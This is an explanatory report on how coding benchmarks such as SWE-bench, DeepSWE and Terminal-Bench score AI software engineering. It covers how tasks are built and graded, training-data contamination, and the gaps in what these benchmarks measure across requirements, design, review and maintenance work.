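# What coding benchmarks leave out: contamination and coverage gaps in the evaluation of AI software engineering

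## What software engineering consists of and how a coding benchmark scores it

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and source code to produce more of both. They also use them to compare agents, which are language models with tools for opening files, running commands and editing code. A company that releases a new model usually publishes its scores beside those of earlier models, and many readers take a higher score to mean that the model is a better software engineer. Whether they are right depends on what software engineers do and how much of it the scoring rule measures.

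The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* is the standard summary of what a competent software engineer should know. It defines software engineering as a "systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach" to developing, operating and maintaining software, and divides the subject into 18 knowledge areas. Writing code falls under one of them, software construction. Requirements, architecture, design, testing, operations, maintenance and security each have a separate area.

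### One feature, from request to upkeep

Suppose the members of a town library want a text message before their books are due. The library's software team receives the request as an issue, an entry in the project's tracker describing a bug or a wanted feature. This issue is one sentence long: "Please remind people before books are due."

That is not yet specific enough to program. An engineer has to find out how many days before the due date to send the message, whether a renewal cancels it, and whether the library may text people who never agreed to it. The engineer writes the answers into a specification: members who have opted in get one message, at ten in the morning, two calendar days before the due date, unless they have renewed. This is requirements work, and the SWEBOK guide names the two faults that trouble it most in real projects as incompleteness, where a need never reaches the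 engineers, and ambiguity, where the wording allows several readings but only one is correct. For example, "two days before" leaves open whether Sundays count, which "two calendar days" settles.

The team then chooses a design. A program could check all the loans every night, or the system could schedule a message when each loan is made. The team picks the nightly job because it handles renewals better. They draw a diagram of the loan database, the job, the message queue and the outside company that sends the texts, and note the reason for their choice underneath.

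The engineer then implements the diagram in perhaps a hundred lines of source code and writes unit tests, small programs that each run part of the software and check the result. One test creates a loan due in two days and checks that the job queues exactly one message. Another renews the loan first and checks that the job queues none. A librarian also tries the feature with a real phone on a spare copy of the system, because unit tests won't detect that a message sounds threatening.

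The engineer now opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse changes, reviews it before it can be merged (accepted into the main version). The maintainer comments that the job loads every loan into memory and will run out of memory at the central branch, and asks the engineer to use the project's existing function for checking consent. The engineer revises the code and the maintainer merges it.

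Deployment puts the merged code into service. It requires configuration, such as the texting company's access key and a switch that turns reminders on at a single branch, and a script that adds a consent column to the live database. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics* lists deployment under operations, along with rollback, data migration and incident management. Maintenance lasts as long as the library keeps the system. Engineers have to update the code when the texting company changes its interface, and fix it when the clocks go back and some members get two messages. An engineer new to the system needs documentation to learn whether the ten o'clock rule was deliberate, because running a program shows what it does but not what it was intended to do.

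These phases do not have to happen in sequence. Under the "waterfall" model, a team finishes each phase before it starts the next, while "agile" teams settle the requirements for each piece of functionality just before building it. In both cases, early mistakes multiply because, according to the IEEE Computer Society, one requirement generally leads to many design decisions, each of which leads to many decisions in the code, and each decision can require several tests.

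Surveys give a rough idea of how much of developers' working time goes to coding. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their last five working days. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than the 12% spent on communication and meetings. Debugging took about 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. Only 8% of those invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. The developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending far more of their week on coding (29%), plus 14% on debugging and 10% on running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, attributes most of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. Coding takes up more than 60% of the week under one broad definition, which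 includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but less than half under any narrow definition. Hours are also a poor guide to importance. The question about consent took ten minutes, but getting it wrong could have put the library in breach of the law.

### How a benchmark scores a task

Early benchmarks tested something much smaller than the library's feature. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check the result. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred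 attempts at each, where one success was enough.

Chen and colleagues scored programs with tests because the older method, comparing the model's text with a reference answer, fails when two programs look different but do the same thing. They added that human developers also judge code by tests. Both points still hold, but HumanEval's problems were a weakness. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published on BLOG@CACM, Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, describes them as coding puzzles that resemble preparation for job interviews more than anyone's daily work. He also considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

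*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) replaced the isolated function with a whole repository, which holds a project's files and their history. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task is based on an issue and the merged pull request that resolved it, which also changed the project's tests. A patch is a file that specifies which lines to remove and which to add. The gold patch is the human-written change to the code in that pull request, and the benchmark uses it as the reference solution. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function.

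OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, reproduces an example from SymPy, an algebra library. According to the issue, the function kernS crashes on the input (2\*x)/(x-1).

1. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix.
2. It returns a patch.
3. A scoring program takes a fresh copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request and applies the model's patch.
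4. The program runs the tests, which the model has never seen.

One hidden test in the SymPy task calls kernS on the expression from the issue and checks the answer. It fails on the old code and passes after the gold patch is applied, so it is a fail-to-pass test. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the gold patch, and are meant to catch patches that fix one thing but break another. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

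The rule is strict. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. The score of the whole benchmark is the pass rate:

pass rate = (number of resolved tasks ÷ number of tasks) × 100%

Take an invented benchmark of five tasks.

| Task | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 51 of 51 | yes |
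| B | 2 of 2 | 40 of 41 | no |
| C | 0 of 1 | 60 of 60 | no |
| D | 3 of 3 | 25 of 25 | yes |
| E | 3 of 4 | 30 of 30 | no |

The patches resolved two of the five tasks, a pass rate of 40%, although they passed 215 of the 218 individual tests, or 98.6%. Scoring by individual test would give 95% to an agent that changed nothing, because it would pass all 207 pass-to-pass tests while resolving no task. On the real benchmark in 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 45 tasks, or 1.96%.

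The benchmark score measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools for searching and editing files. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a case in which a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

Hidden tests can also require behavior that isn't described in the issue. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether this is intended. The developers decided in the pull request to retire the setting, so the test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read. A model that made the setting work would score zero, even though that is a sensible way to fix the reported problem.

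A benchmark like SWE-bench Verified tests only the step from a written issue to working code. Before the model starts, somebody has noticed and described the problem, and somebody else has written the tests that define success. The task ends once the tests have run, so no maintainer reads the patch and nobody deploys or maintains it. Brand and Denain call this a narrow slice of software engineering, but they also hold that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own.

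### Contamination and coverage gaps

A high pass rate can mislead in two unrelated ways. The first is contamination, which is a model's exposure to a benchmark's problems or solutions before or during the evaluation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test items in the training data as contamination, as well as exact copies. The concern dates back to HumanEval. Chen and colleagues wrote its problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied Codex's training data, already held solutions to many published problems.

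A coverage gap is a part of real engineering work that a benchmark, or a set of benchmarks, does not measure. (Programmers use "test coverage" for something else, the share of code lines that tests execute.)

Two invented benchmarks show that contamination and coverage gaps are separate faults. The first, Open Shelf, has 700 tasks, a hundred from each of the seven phases in the library's story, and experts grade the specifications, diagrams and review comments as well as the code. Someone posted all the answers online two years ago, and every recent model has trained on them. One such model scores 90%. The makers then write 700 new tasks of the same kinds and difficulty and keep them private. The model scores 60% on these, so 30 points of its original score came from memorized answers.

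Locked Drawer also has 700 tasks, all of them bug fixes in private company code that no model has seen. The same model scores 60%, and it scores 60% again on a second secret batch. This is a valid measure of bug fixing, but it doesn't show whether the model would have asked about consent, or noticed in review that the nightly job would run out of memory. A third batch of secret bug fixes wouldn't show this either, so while fresh tasks are enough to fix Open Shelf, Locked Drawer needs different kinds of tasks.

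A benchmark can have both coverage gaps and contamination, and fixing one does not fix the other. BLOG@CACM therefore lists them separately among the questions to ask of any benchmark: does it represent the work that people want AI to help with, and did the model already see the answers in training?

### Construct validity

Engineering ability, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

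Suppose a driving test takes place entirely in an empty car park, where the candidate reverses into a bay, turns in a tight space and stops on a line. If marked fairly, the test is a good measure of handling a car at walking pace, but a driving licence is supposed to cover junctions, motorways, rain and other people too. The test lacks content validity, the part of construct validity that concerns coverage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes content validity as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. A candidate who had practised on the same marked course the night before would also spoil the test, but that problem is contamination, and moving the cones would fix it.

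Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) argue in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* that good code that passes its tests may be evidence of skill at implementation, but does not establish an ability to understand requirements, design architectures, review code or maintain existing systems.

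A narrow coding benchmark might still predict how well a model does the work it leaves out, which psychologists call predictive validity, and it costs much less to run than a broader test. A driving test held in a car park could plausibly predict how people drive on the road, because few people train for the car park alone. But Chandra notes that machine-learning researchers like large, automatically scored benchmarks because they give a signal to improve against, and that companies have commercial reasons to compete on the popular ones. Heavy practice on one kind of task could raise the score without improving the rest of the work. If scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together, that is some evidence of a shared ability, but the benchmarks may all leave out the same work. Performance on that work would still have to be tested directly.

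## A survey of 178 benchmarks by phase of development

A coverage table can show whether coding benchmarks all leave out the same work, by setting them against phases or activities and marking which each one measures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made one for 178 benchmarks and five phases (requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance) in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, first posted in May 2025 and revised since. About 61% of the benchmarks test implementation, 5% test requirements and 3% test design. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, sorted 291 benchmarks by task instead and got rather different percentages. Few benchmarks in either survey cover requirements or design. The other results depend largely on how the researchers searched, what they counted as one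 benchmark and which categories they used.

### Building the table

Wang and colleagues searched four academic databases with 20 phrases, such as "Code LLMs" and "AI for Software Design", and found 1,347 papers, which they filtered by hand to 321. Papers had to date from 2022 or later and deal with language models in software engineering. The researchers gave priority to well-known journals and conferences, and to preprints with many citations or GitHub stars, and they included any paper that proposed a benchmark for code. They then checked the references in these papers, and later papers that cited them, and added 140 more, for a total of 461. Two of the researchers reviewed each paper independently, and a third settled disagreements.

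Some of the 178 benchmarks in these papers are much older than 2022, because researchers still test language models on datasets made for earlier kinds of software. The oldest, a collection of requirements called PROMISE, dates from 2005.

Wang and colleagues assigned each benchmark to the phase it mainly tests, or to a cross-phase group if it plainly spanned several. For all but the cross-phase group, they also recorded whether the data came from real projects, whether the model could take more than one turn, how the scoring worked and what the makers had done to prevent contamination. The rows of their tables add up as follows.

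| Phase | Benchmarks | Share of 178 | Rows with "None" against contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | 5.1% | 8 |
| Design | 5 | 2.8% | 5 |
| Implementation | 109 | 61.2% | 83 |
| Testing | 22 | 12.4% | 19 |
| Maintenance | 27 | 15.2% | 23 |
| Cross-phase | 6 | 3.4% | not recorded |

### What each phase contains

The benchmarks cover less than their phase names suggest. Most of the nine requirements benchmarks test how well a model reads requirements that somebody else has written. In PROMISE, for example, the model sorts requirements from 15 projects into types. One of the few that involve writing a specification covers only management systems for university clubs, and people score the results by hand. Another, rSDE-Bench, turns the requirements into programming tasks and scores the code with unit tests. Eight of the nine give the model a single turn, so it cannot ask questions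 like the library engineer's about consent.

Wang and colleagues found no public benchmark for requirements management, the work of keeping requirements consistent as they change. Only one of the nine allows for changing requirements, and only partially.

The design phase has five entries, and three of them concern existing screens. In Rico, the model searches a collection of user interfaces. In Screen2Words, it summarizes what a phone screen shows, and the third entry also involves description and retrieval. These tasks have fixed reference answers, so they are easy to score, but a model could do well on all three without designing an interface. The other two entries are about algorithms, and only BLADE tests whether a model can come up with new ones. The survey found no public benchmark for software architecture or database design. The library team's choice of a nightly job was an architectural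 decision, so none of the five entries would test it.

The testing column is also misleading. Sixteen of its 22 benchmarks are for vulnerability detection, where the usual task is to say whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Three more are for finding ordinary defects. Models write tests in the remaining three, which are 1.7% of the 178. All of the 22 except SWT-Bench use single functions. In SWT-Bench, an agent works in a whole repository and writes tests that reproduce a reported issue.

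Of the 27 maintenance benchmarks, nine cover program repair, five cover vulnerability repair, three each cover code editing, log parsing (extracting structured information from the messages a running system records) and clone detection (finding duplicated code), and two each cover decompilation and the misuse of programming interfaces. Wang and colleagues had a separate column for whether a maintenance benchmark reflects the way software evolves, and they ticked it only for SWA-Bench, SWEE-Bench and SWE-EVO. A typical repair task starts from a fixed copy of the code with a known fault, like the library's duplicate messages when the clocks went back. It doesn't involve keeping the reminders working through several years of changes by the texting company, where each repair has to work with the earlier ones.

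Even the implementation phase includes several kinds of task. Of its 109 entries, 59 are for generating or completing code. Another 34 cover database queries, questions about code, translation between programming languages, summaries and similar tasks. The last 16 cover what the survey calls non-functional properties, and some of these are only distantly related to building software. HMCorp, for instance, tests whether a system can tell AI-written code from human code, and FairCoder tests for social bias in generated programs.

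### The contamination column

Of the 172 benchmarks with an entry for contamination, 138 (80%) have "None", one has a dash, and the other 33 name some precaution. The most common precaution, with 14 entries, is a time cutoff, which means using only material that appeared after a model's training data ended. Nine benchmarks reword or rearrange existing problems, and eight add new problems over time. One encrypts its data, and one submits the model's answers to a live programming contest site whose tests are hidden.

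A time cutoff becomes less effective as new models are trained. According to Hu and colleagues, the test problems in CodeContests all appeared after September 21, 2021, which prevented contamination in models trained before then but not in models trained since. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that fixed defenses can't keep up with growing training sets, and they recommend continual updates and online evaluation.

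The column records whether a benchmark's makers took a precaution, not whether models have seen the answers. HumanEval is marked "None", although its makers wrote the problems by hand as a precaution. This protected the first model they tested, but the problems have been public since 2021.

SWE-bench has the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues credit it with "Updates", and anyone can indeed collect newer issues by the same method. But the benchmark is a fixed set of tasks from 2023, and newer tasks elsewhere don't reduce the advantage of a model that has seen the solutions to these. Satish Chandra, on BLOG@CACM, notes that models score far lower on SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection built from issues that postdate their training, and sees this as a possible sign of contamination. Later audits of SWE-bench Verified found more direct evidence that models had seen the solutions. So 80% is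 a fair count of benchmarks without a stated defense, but some of the other 20% may still be contaminated.

### What a count of benchmarks misses

The percentages by phase give every benchmark equal weight, however many people use it. Wang and colleagues also counted how often each benchmark appeared in the papers they collected. HumanEval appeared in 62 papers and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, in 46. Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs and the usual choice for program repair, appeared in 13. If the survey had weighted benchmarks by use, short coding problems would almost certainly have made up a larger share.

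Counting entries also makes the field look more varied than it is, because at least eight of the 178 are built on HumanEval's problems. HumanEval+ adds tests, HumanEval-X and several others translate the problems into more programming languages, and HumanEvalPack, which counts as maintenance, plants bugs in the reference solutions for the model to fix. All eight are marked "None" for measures against contamination, and a model that had memorized the original solutions could have an advantage on each.

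A benchmark can also exist without anyone competing on it. Chandra writes on BLOG@CACM that researchers have proposed benchmarks for code review, code transformation and debugging, but that none has caught on widely. AI companies use far fewer than 178 benchmarks in their model reports, and a type of task can be missing from those reports for years after an academic group has published a benchmark for it.

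The rule of one phase per benchmark causes trouble of its own. SWE-bench counts as maintenance, under program repair, which is defensible because its tasks are changes to existing projects. But similar benchmarks ended up in other places:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Changes the code to resolve an issue | Maintenance |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that reproduce an issue | Testing |
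| FEA-Bench | Adds a feature to an existing repository | Implementation |
| SWE-PolyBench | Fixes bugs, adds features and refactors | Cross-phase |

All four benchmarks use public repositories and mostly involve small changes to them. Each placement makes sense on its own, but a reader who finds the benchmarks in four different columns could conclude that they cover four different kinds of work. A reader who knows only that 61% of benchmarks are for implementation could also wrongly assume that SWE-bench is among them.

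None of the survey's five phases is specifically for code review, deployment or operation, and none of its 20 search phrases names them. A paper about them would turn up only if it matched a broader phrase or another paper cited it. The same is true of environment setup, which means installing everything a project needs before it will run. *EnvBench* (2025) has models write a script that configures a repository, and *MEnvAgent* (2026) compares five benchmarks of this kind that preceded its own, including *EnvBench*. Each has between 40 and 994 tasks, and none appears in the tables of Wang and colleagues. When the survey has no category for some kind of work, it can mean that nobody has built a benchmark for it, or only that the survey's search didn't target one.

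The tables also go out of date quickly. Hu and colleagues counted 81 new benchmarks in 2024 and another 42 in 2025 before their search ended that June. The tables by Wang and colleagues list nothing dated after 2025, so they lack the 1,000 setup tasks in *MEnvAgent* and the 112 in *EnvPilot* (2026), where an agent has to build a project and get at least one of the project's test suites to run. They also lack DesBench, which *From What to How* (2026) introduced to test whether models can understand, produce and follow software designs. The finding of "no public benchmark for architectural design" described the papers in the survey, and it needs rechecking before anyone repeats it as current.

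### The same benchmarks under other headings

Hu and colleagues started from earlier literature reviews, searched nine digital libraries and kept benchmarks released before June 2025 that someone had already used to evaluate a language model. They group these under six headings. "Coding assistant" covers generating, summarizing and translating code. "Quality management" covers finding and fixing bugs and security flaws, which Wang and colleagues divide between testing and maintenance. "AIOps" (AI for IT operations) is a separate heading.

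The middle column below regroups the first survey's 178 benchmarks under the second survey's headings to show the effect of the headings alone. The 33 benchmarks for detecting and repairing faults move to quality management, and the three for log parsing move to AIOps.

| Heading | 178 benchmarks by phase | The same 178, regrouped by task | The 291 benchmarks of Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
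| Requirements and design | 14 (8%) | 14 (8%) | 25 (9%) |
| Implementation or coding assistant | 109 (61%) | 109 (61%) | 124 (43%) |
| Testing | 22 (12%) | 3 (2%) | 25 (9%) |
| Maintenance | 27 (15%) | 10 (6%) | 13 (4%) |
| Quality management | no such heading | 33 (19%) | 111 (38%) |
| AIOps | no such heading | 3 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| Cross-phase | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) | no such heading |

Testing drops from 12% to 2% without a single benchmark being added or removed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a different way of classifying benchmarks could lead to "slightly different conclusions", which is an understatement for testing and maintenance. (Their own figures add up to 304 because 13 benchmarks count under more than one heading, so the last column comes to more than 100%.)

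The fall in coding's share from 61% to 43% has another cause: the second survey contains many more security datasets, with around 75 benchmarks for vulnerabilities against 21 in the first. Neither survey is a random sample of a known population of benchmarks, and it isn't clear what that population would be, so neither percentage is an estimate of the true share.

The two surveys mean largely different things by "maintenance". Hu and colleagues use it for code review, clone detection and refactoring, and only clone detection is also a maintenance task in the first survey. They list seven benchmarks for code review, most of which compare a model's output with what a human wrote, using exact matches or overlapping words. If a model reviewing the library's pull request warned that the nightly job would run out of memory, but the maintainer's actual comment was about the consent function, the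 warning would score close to zero. A column for review would therefore contain seven marks but give little evidence of whether models are good reviewers.

The AIOps heading has a similar weakness. Four of its six benchmarks are about writing logging statements, and the other two are about parsing logs. None covers deploying a system, rolling back a bad release or handling an outage.

In an apparent contradiction, Hu and colleagues list two benchmarks for requirements management, where Wang and colleagues found none. The word "public" may explain the difference, since one of the two uses a proprietary IBM dataset of conflicting and duplicate requirements and the other comes from projects at China Merchants Bank. Hu and colleagues say researchers still rely on old collections such as PROMISE mainly because companies treat their requirements as confidential. Their heading "requirements and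 design" also makes design look better covered than it is, because all four of its subdivisions are stages of requirements work.

Requirements and design account for only 8% or 9% of the benchmarks, whichever headings one uses, and a closer look at the individual benchmarks shows even thinner coverage. The shares for testing and maintenance depend on the headings, so anyone quoting them should say what the headings include. Nor should the 61% be expected to match the 11% of working time that Microsoft developers reported spending on code. One good, widely used benchmark for requirements would do more to close the gap than many poor ones.

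### DevBench and the whole development cycle

A different response to gaps between benchmarks is to build one that covers everything. *DevBench* (2024), an early attempt, has 22 projects in four programming languages and splits each into five tasks. All of them start from a product requirements document, which describes what the finished program should do.

| Task | What the model produces | How its work is scored |
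|---|---|---|
| Software design | Diagrams of the program's classes and their interactions, and a plan of its files | Subjective judgment |
| Environment setup | Files listing the other software the program needs | Share of usage examples that run |
| Implementation | The code | Reference unit and acceptance tests |
| Acceptance testing | Tests of the whole program's behavior | Running the tests against the reference code |
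| Unit testing | Tests of individual parts | The same, plus the share of code lines the tests execute |

The models of early 2024 did badly. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, scored highest, but got less than 10% on implementing a repository. The models struggled to understand how a project's files fitted together, get the code to compile and use more advanced programming concepts. *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, renames the benchmark DevEval and reaches the same overall conclusion. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *DevEval*, has 1,825 code-generation tasks and is the one the first survey counts as implementation.) These scores don't show what current models can do, but the benchmark's design is still instructive.

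Each task begins with reference material, whatever the model produced in the task before. If a model misreads the requirements and draws the wrong diagrams, it still gets the correct diagrams for the coding task. The advantage is that a low score on implementation can't be caused by a bad design. But early mistakes compound in a real project, and here they don't carry over to the next task. A model could therefore get respectable scores on all five tasks and still be unable to carry one project from start to finish.

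Wang and colleagues call this benchmark the only one to cover all phases of development, but it covers only three of the five phases they list: design, implementation and testing. The requirements document is finished before the model starts, so there is no requirements work, and the project ends when the tests have run, so there is no maintenance. The benchmark also covers environment setup, which is not among their phases. Hu and colleagues classify it under code generation. Contamination is a separate worry, because all 22 projects come from open-source software, as *From What to How* notes.

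*RealBench*, a later benchmark, continues in this direction by giving models a system design as diagrams and having them write the entire repository. The models were good at creating the modules that the diagrams called for, but their code often contained syntax and logic errors. Generating everything at once worked best for small repositories, while complex ones came out better one module at a time. As in the implementation task in *DevBench*, the design already specified the modules, so the models did not have to choose them.

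## The nine benchmarks in the model reports of autumn 2026

Very few of the benchmarks in those surveys appear when a company announces a new model. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the evaluation reports for the three newest leading models at the time: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They recorded what ability each benchmark is supposed to measure and how it scores a model's work.

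The companies base broad claims on results like these. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens its coding section by calling the model the best for software engineering to date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that its model "leads in agentic coding".

### Labels and pass rates

| Benchmark | Model reports that use it | Ability, as the study labels it | Main figures |
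|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | All three | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | All three | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate, weighted rubric score |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Not analysed | Mean score from 0 to 100% |
| SWE Atlas | GPT-6 Astra | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate, rubric pass rate |
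| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 5.5 | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Opus 5.5 | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 5.5 | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Gemini 4 Argon | Web development (inferred) | Workflow accuracy |

Berndt and colleagues left FrontierSWE out of this part of the analysis because the blog post introducing it gave too little detail. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of what they measure. For the remaining six, one researcher inferred a label from how the makers described their tasks.

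Seven of the eight report a pass rate, and for five of those it is the only main figure. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, reports workflow accuracy, which is a kind of pass rate with a more forgiving rule. A workflow is a series of steps that a user would take in a web application, such as signing up and placing an order, and it passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The benchmark has 964 workflows and 10,131 steps, so an average workflow has ten or eleven steps and can pass with one failed step but not two. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark's score is the average over all the applications tested.

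Berndt and colleagues point out that the number of figures a benchmark reports doesn't settle whether its tasks cover enough. A single pass rate could be very informative if it covered a wide range of tasks, each with a good acceptance rule. But one percentage can't show which parts of the work went well, and "pass" means something different on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual it means that the tests passed, while on FrontierCode a patch can pass every test and still fail because it changed files it didn't need to change.

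### Where the tasks come from and what grades them

Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Epoch AI notes that this limits contamination. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves, so a solution doesn't have to resemble the task author's. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% in OpenAI's results. Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported 49% for that model in July, and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 73.8% in OpenAI's table in September.

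FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and decided what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests check some of these requirements, and a language model judges others, such as readability, against the maintainers' written criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion, which Cognition calls a blocker, scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June, 51.8%. On version 1.1, OpenAI reported 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

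FrontierSWE has only 34 tasks, but an agent may spend 20 hours on each. Examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig and training a model to forecast the weather. Automated checks score each attempt from 0 to 100%, and the headline figure is the mean of five attempts per task. In Google DeepMind's results table of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.5%, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 62.3%.

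Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Each task counts as resolved or not. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score in Google DeepMind's table, at 65.2%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.3% for the previous Sonnet. The two companies' figures come from separate runs, which can affect the scores. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's table and 52.0% in Google's.

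Vibe Code Bench asks a model to build a web application from a written description, with no starting code. GPT-5 generated the 100 specifications, people reviewed and corrected them, and half stay hidden for the final test. An agent operates each finished application through a browser to check whether its workflows succeed. Google used the benchmark for Gemini 4 Argon in October but didn't include it in its November table.

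The last two extend SWE-bench's way of collecting and grading tasks to languages other than Python. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages. The latest figures are second-hand. CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (2026), a vendor's comparison that mostly repeats the companies' own numbers, gives 84.4% for Opus 4.8.

SWE-bench Multimodal originally had 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript libraries, used for purposes such as drawing diagrams and maps. Each task's description or tests include images or video, so the model may have to work from a screenshot of a badly drawn chart. gmagazine, another secondary source, reports 59.4% for Claude Opus 5, up from 38.4%.

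(SWE-Bench Pro uses similar tasks from a wider set of projects, some of them private, and SWE Atlas has separate sections for questions about code, writing tests and refactoring.)

A model's standing depends heavily on which of these benchmarks one looks at. OpenAI's table includes three of them for six models:

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode, hardest 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
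| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 50.9% |

Among these six models, DeepSWE scores are a poor guide to Terminal-Bench scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores nearly the same as GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but almost 39 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 is last on DeepSWE and second on Terminal-Bench. Six models are too few to establish how the benchmarks relate, and the agent software around each model also affects its scores.

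The table also gives mixed support to OpenAI's claim. GPT-6 Astra's lead on DeepSWE is 0.3 points, about a third of one task. On FrontierCode it is slightly behind two Claude models, even though OpenAI ran it with an added instruction. The instruction told the model to avoid unrelated changes and needless test files and to aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it didn't tune this instruction for the benchmark, and that a similar one is part of its coding product. But the instruction covers several things FrontierCode grades, so the score measures the model's performance with that help.

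### The nine benchmarks by activity

The table below compares the nine benchmarks across eleven kinds of engineering work. "Scored" means the grader checks the product of that work in at least some tasks. "Needed" means a system would usually have to do the work to finish the tasks, but gets credit only for something else. A dash means the tasks don't call for it. The marks are this report's judgements, based on published descriptions of the tasks and graders. Berndt and colleagues did not make a table like this.

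| Activity | DeepSWE | Frontier-Code | Frontier-SWE | SWE Atlas | Multi-lingual | Multi-modal | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench | Vibe Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | – | needed | – | needed | needed | needed | – | – | – |
| Design | needed | needed | needed | needed | – | – | needed | – | needed |
| New code | scored | scored | scored | – | scored | – | scored | scored | scored |
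| Bug fixing | – | scored | – | – | scored | scored | scored | needed | – |
| Refactoring | needed | scored | needed | scored | – | – | – | – | – |
| Test writing | – | scored | – | scored | – | – | – | – | – |
| Code comprehension | needed | needed | needed | scored | needed | needed | needed | needed | – |
| Review | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Documentation | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
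| Configuration and deployment | – | needed | – | – | – | – | – | scored | needed |
| Operation | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Many of these cells could have gone another way.

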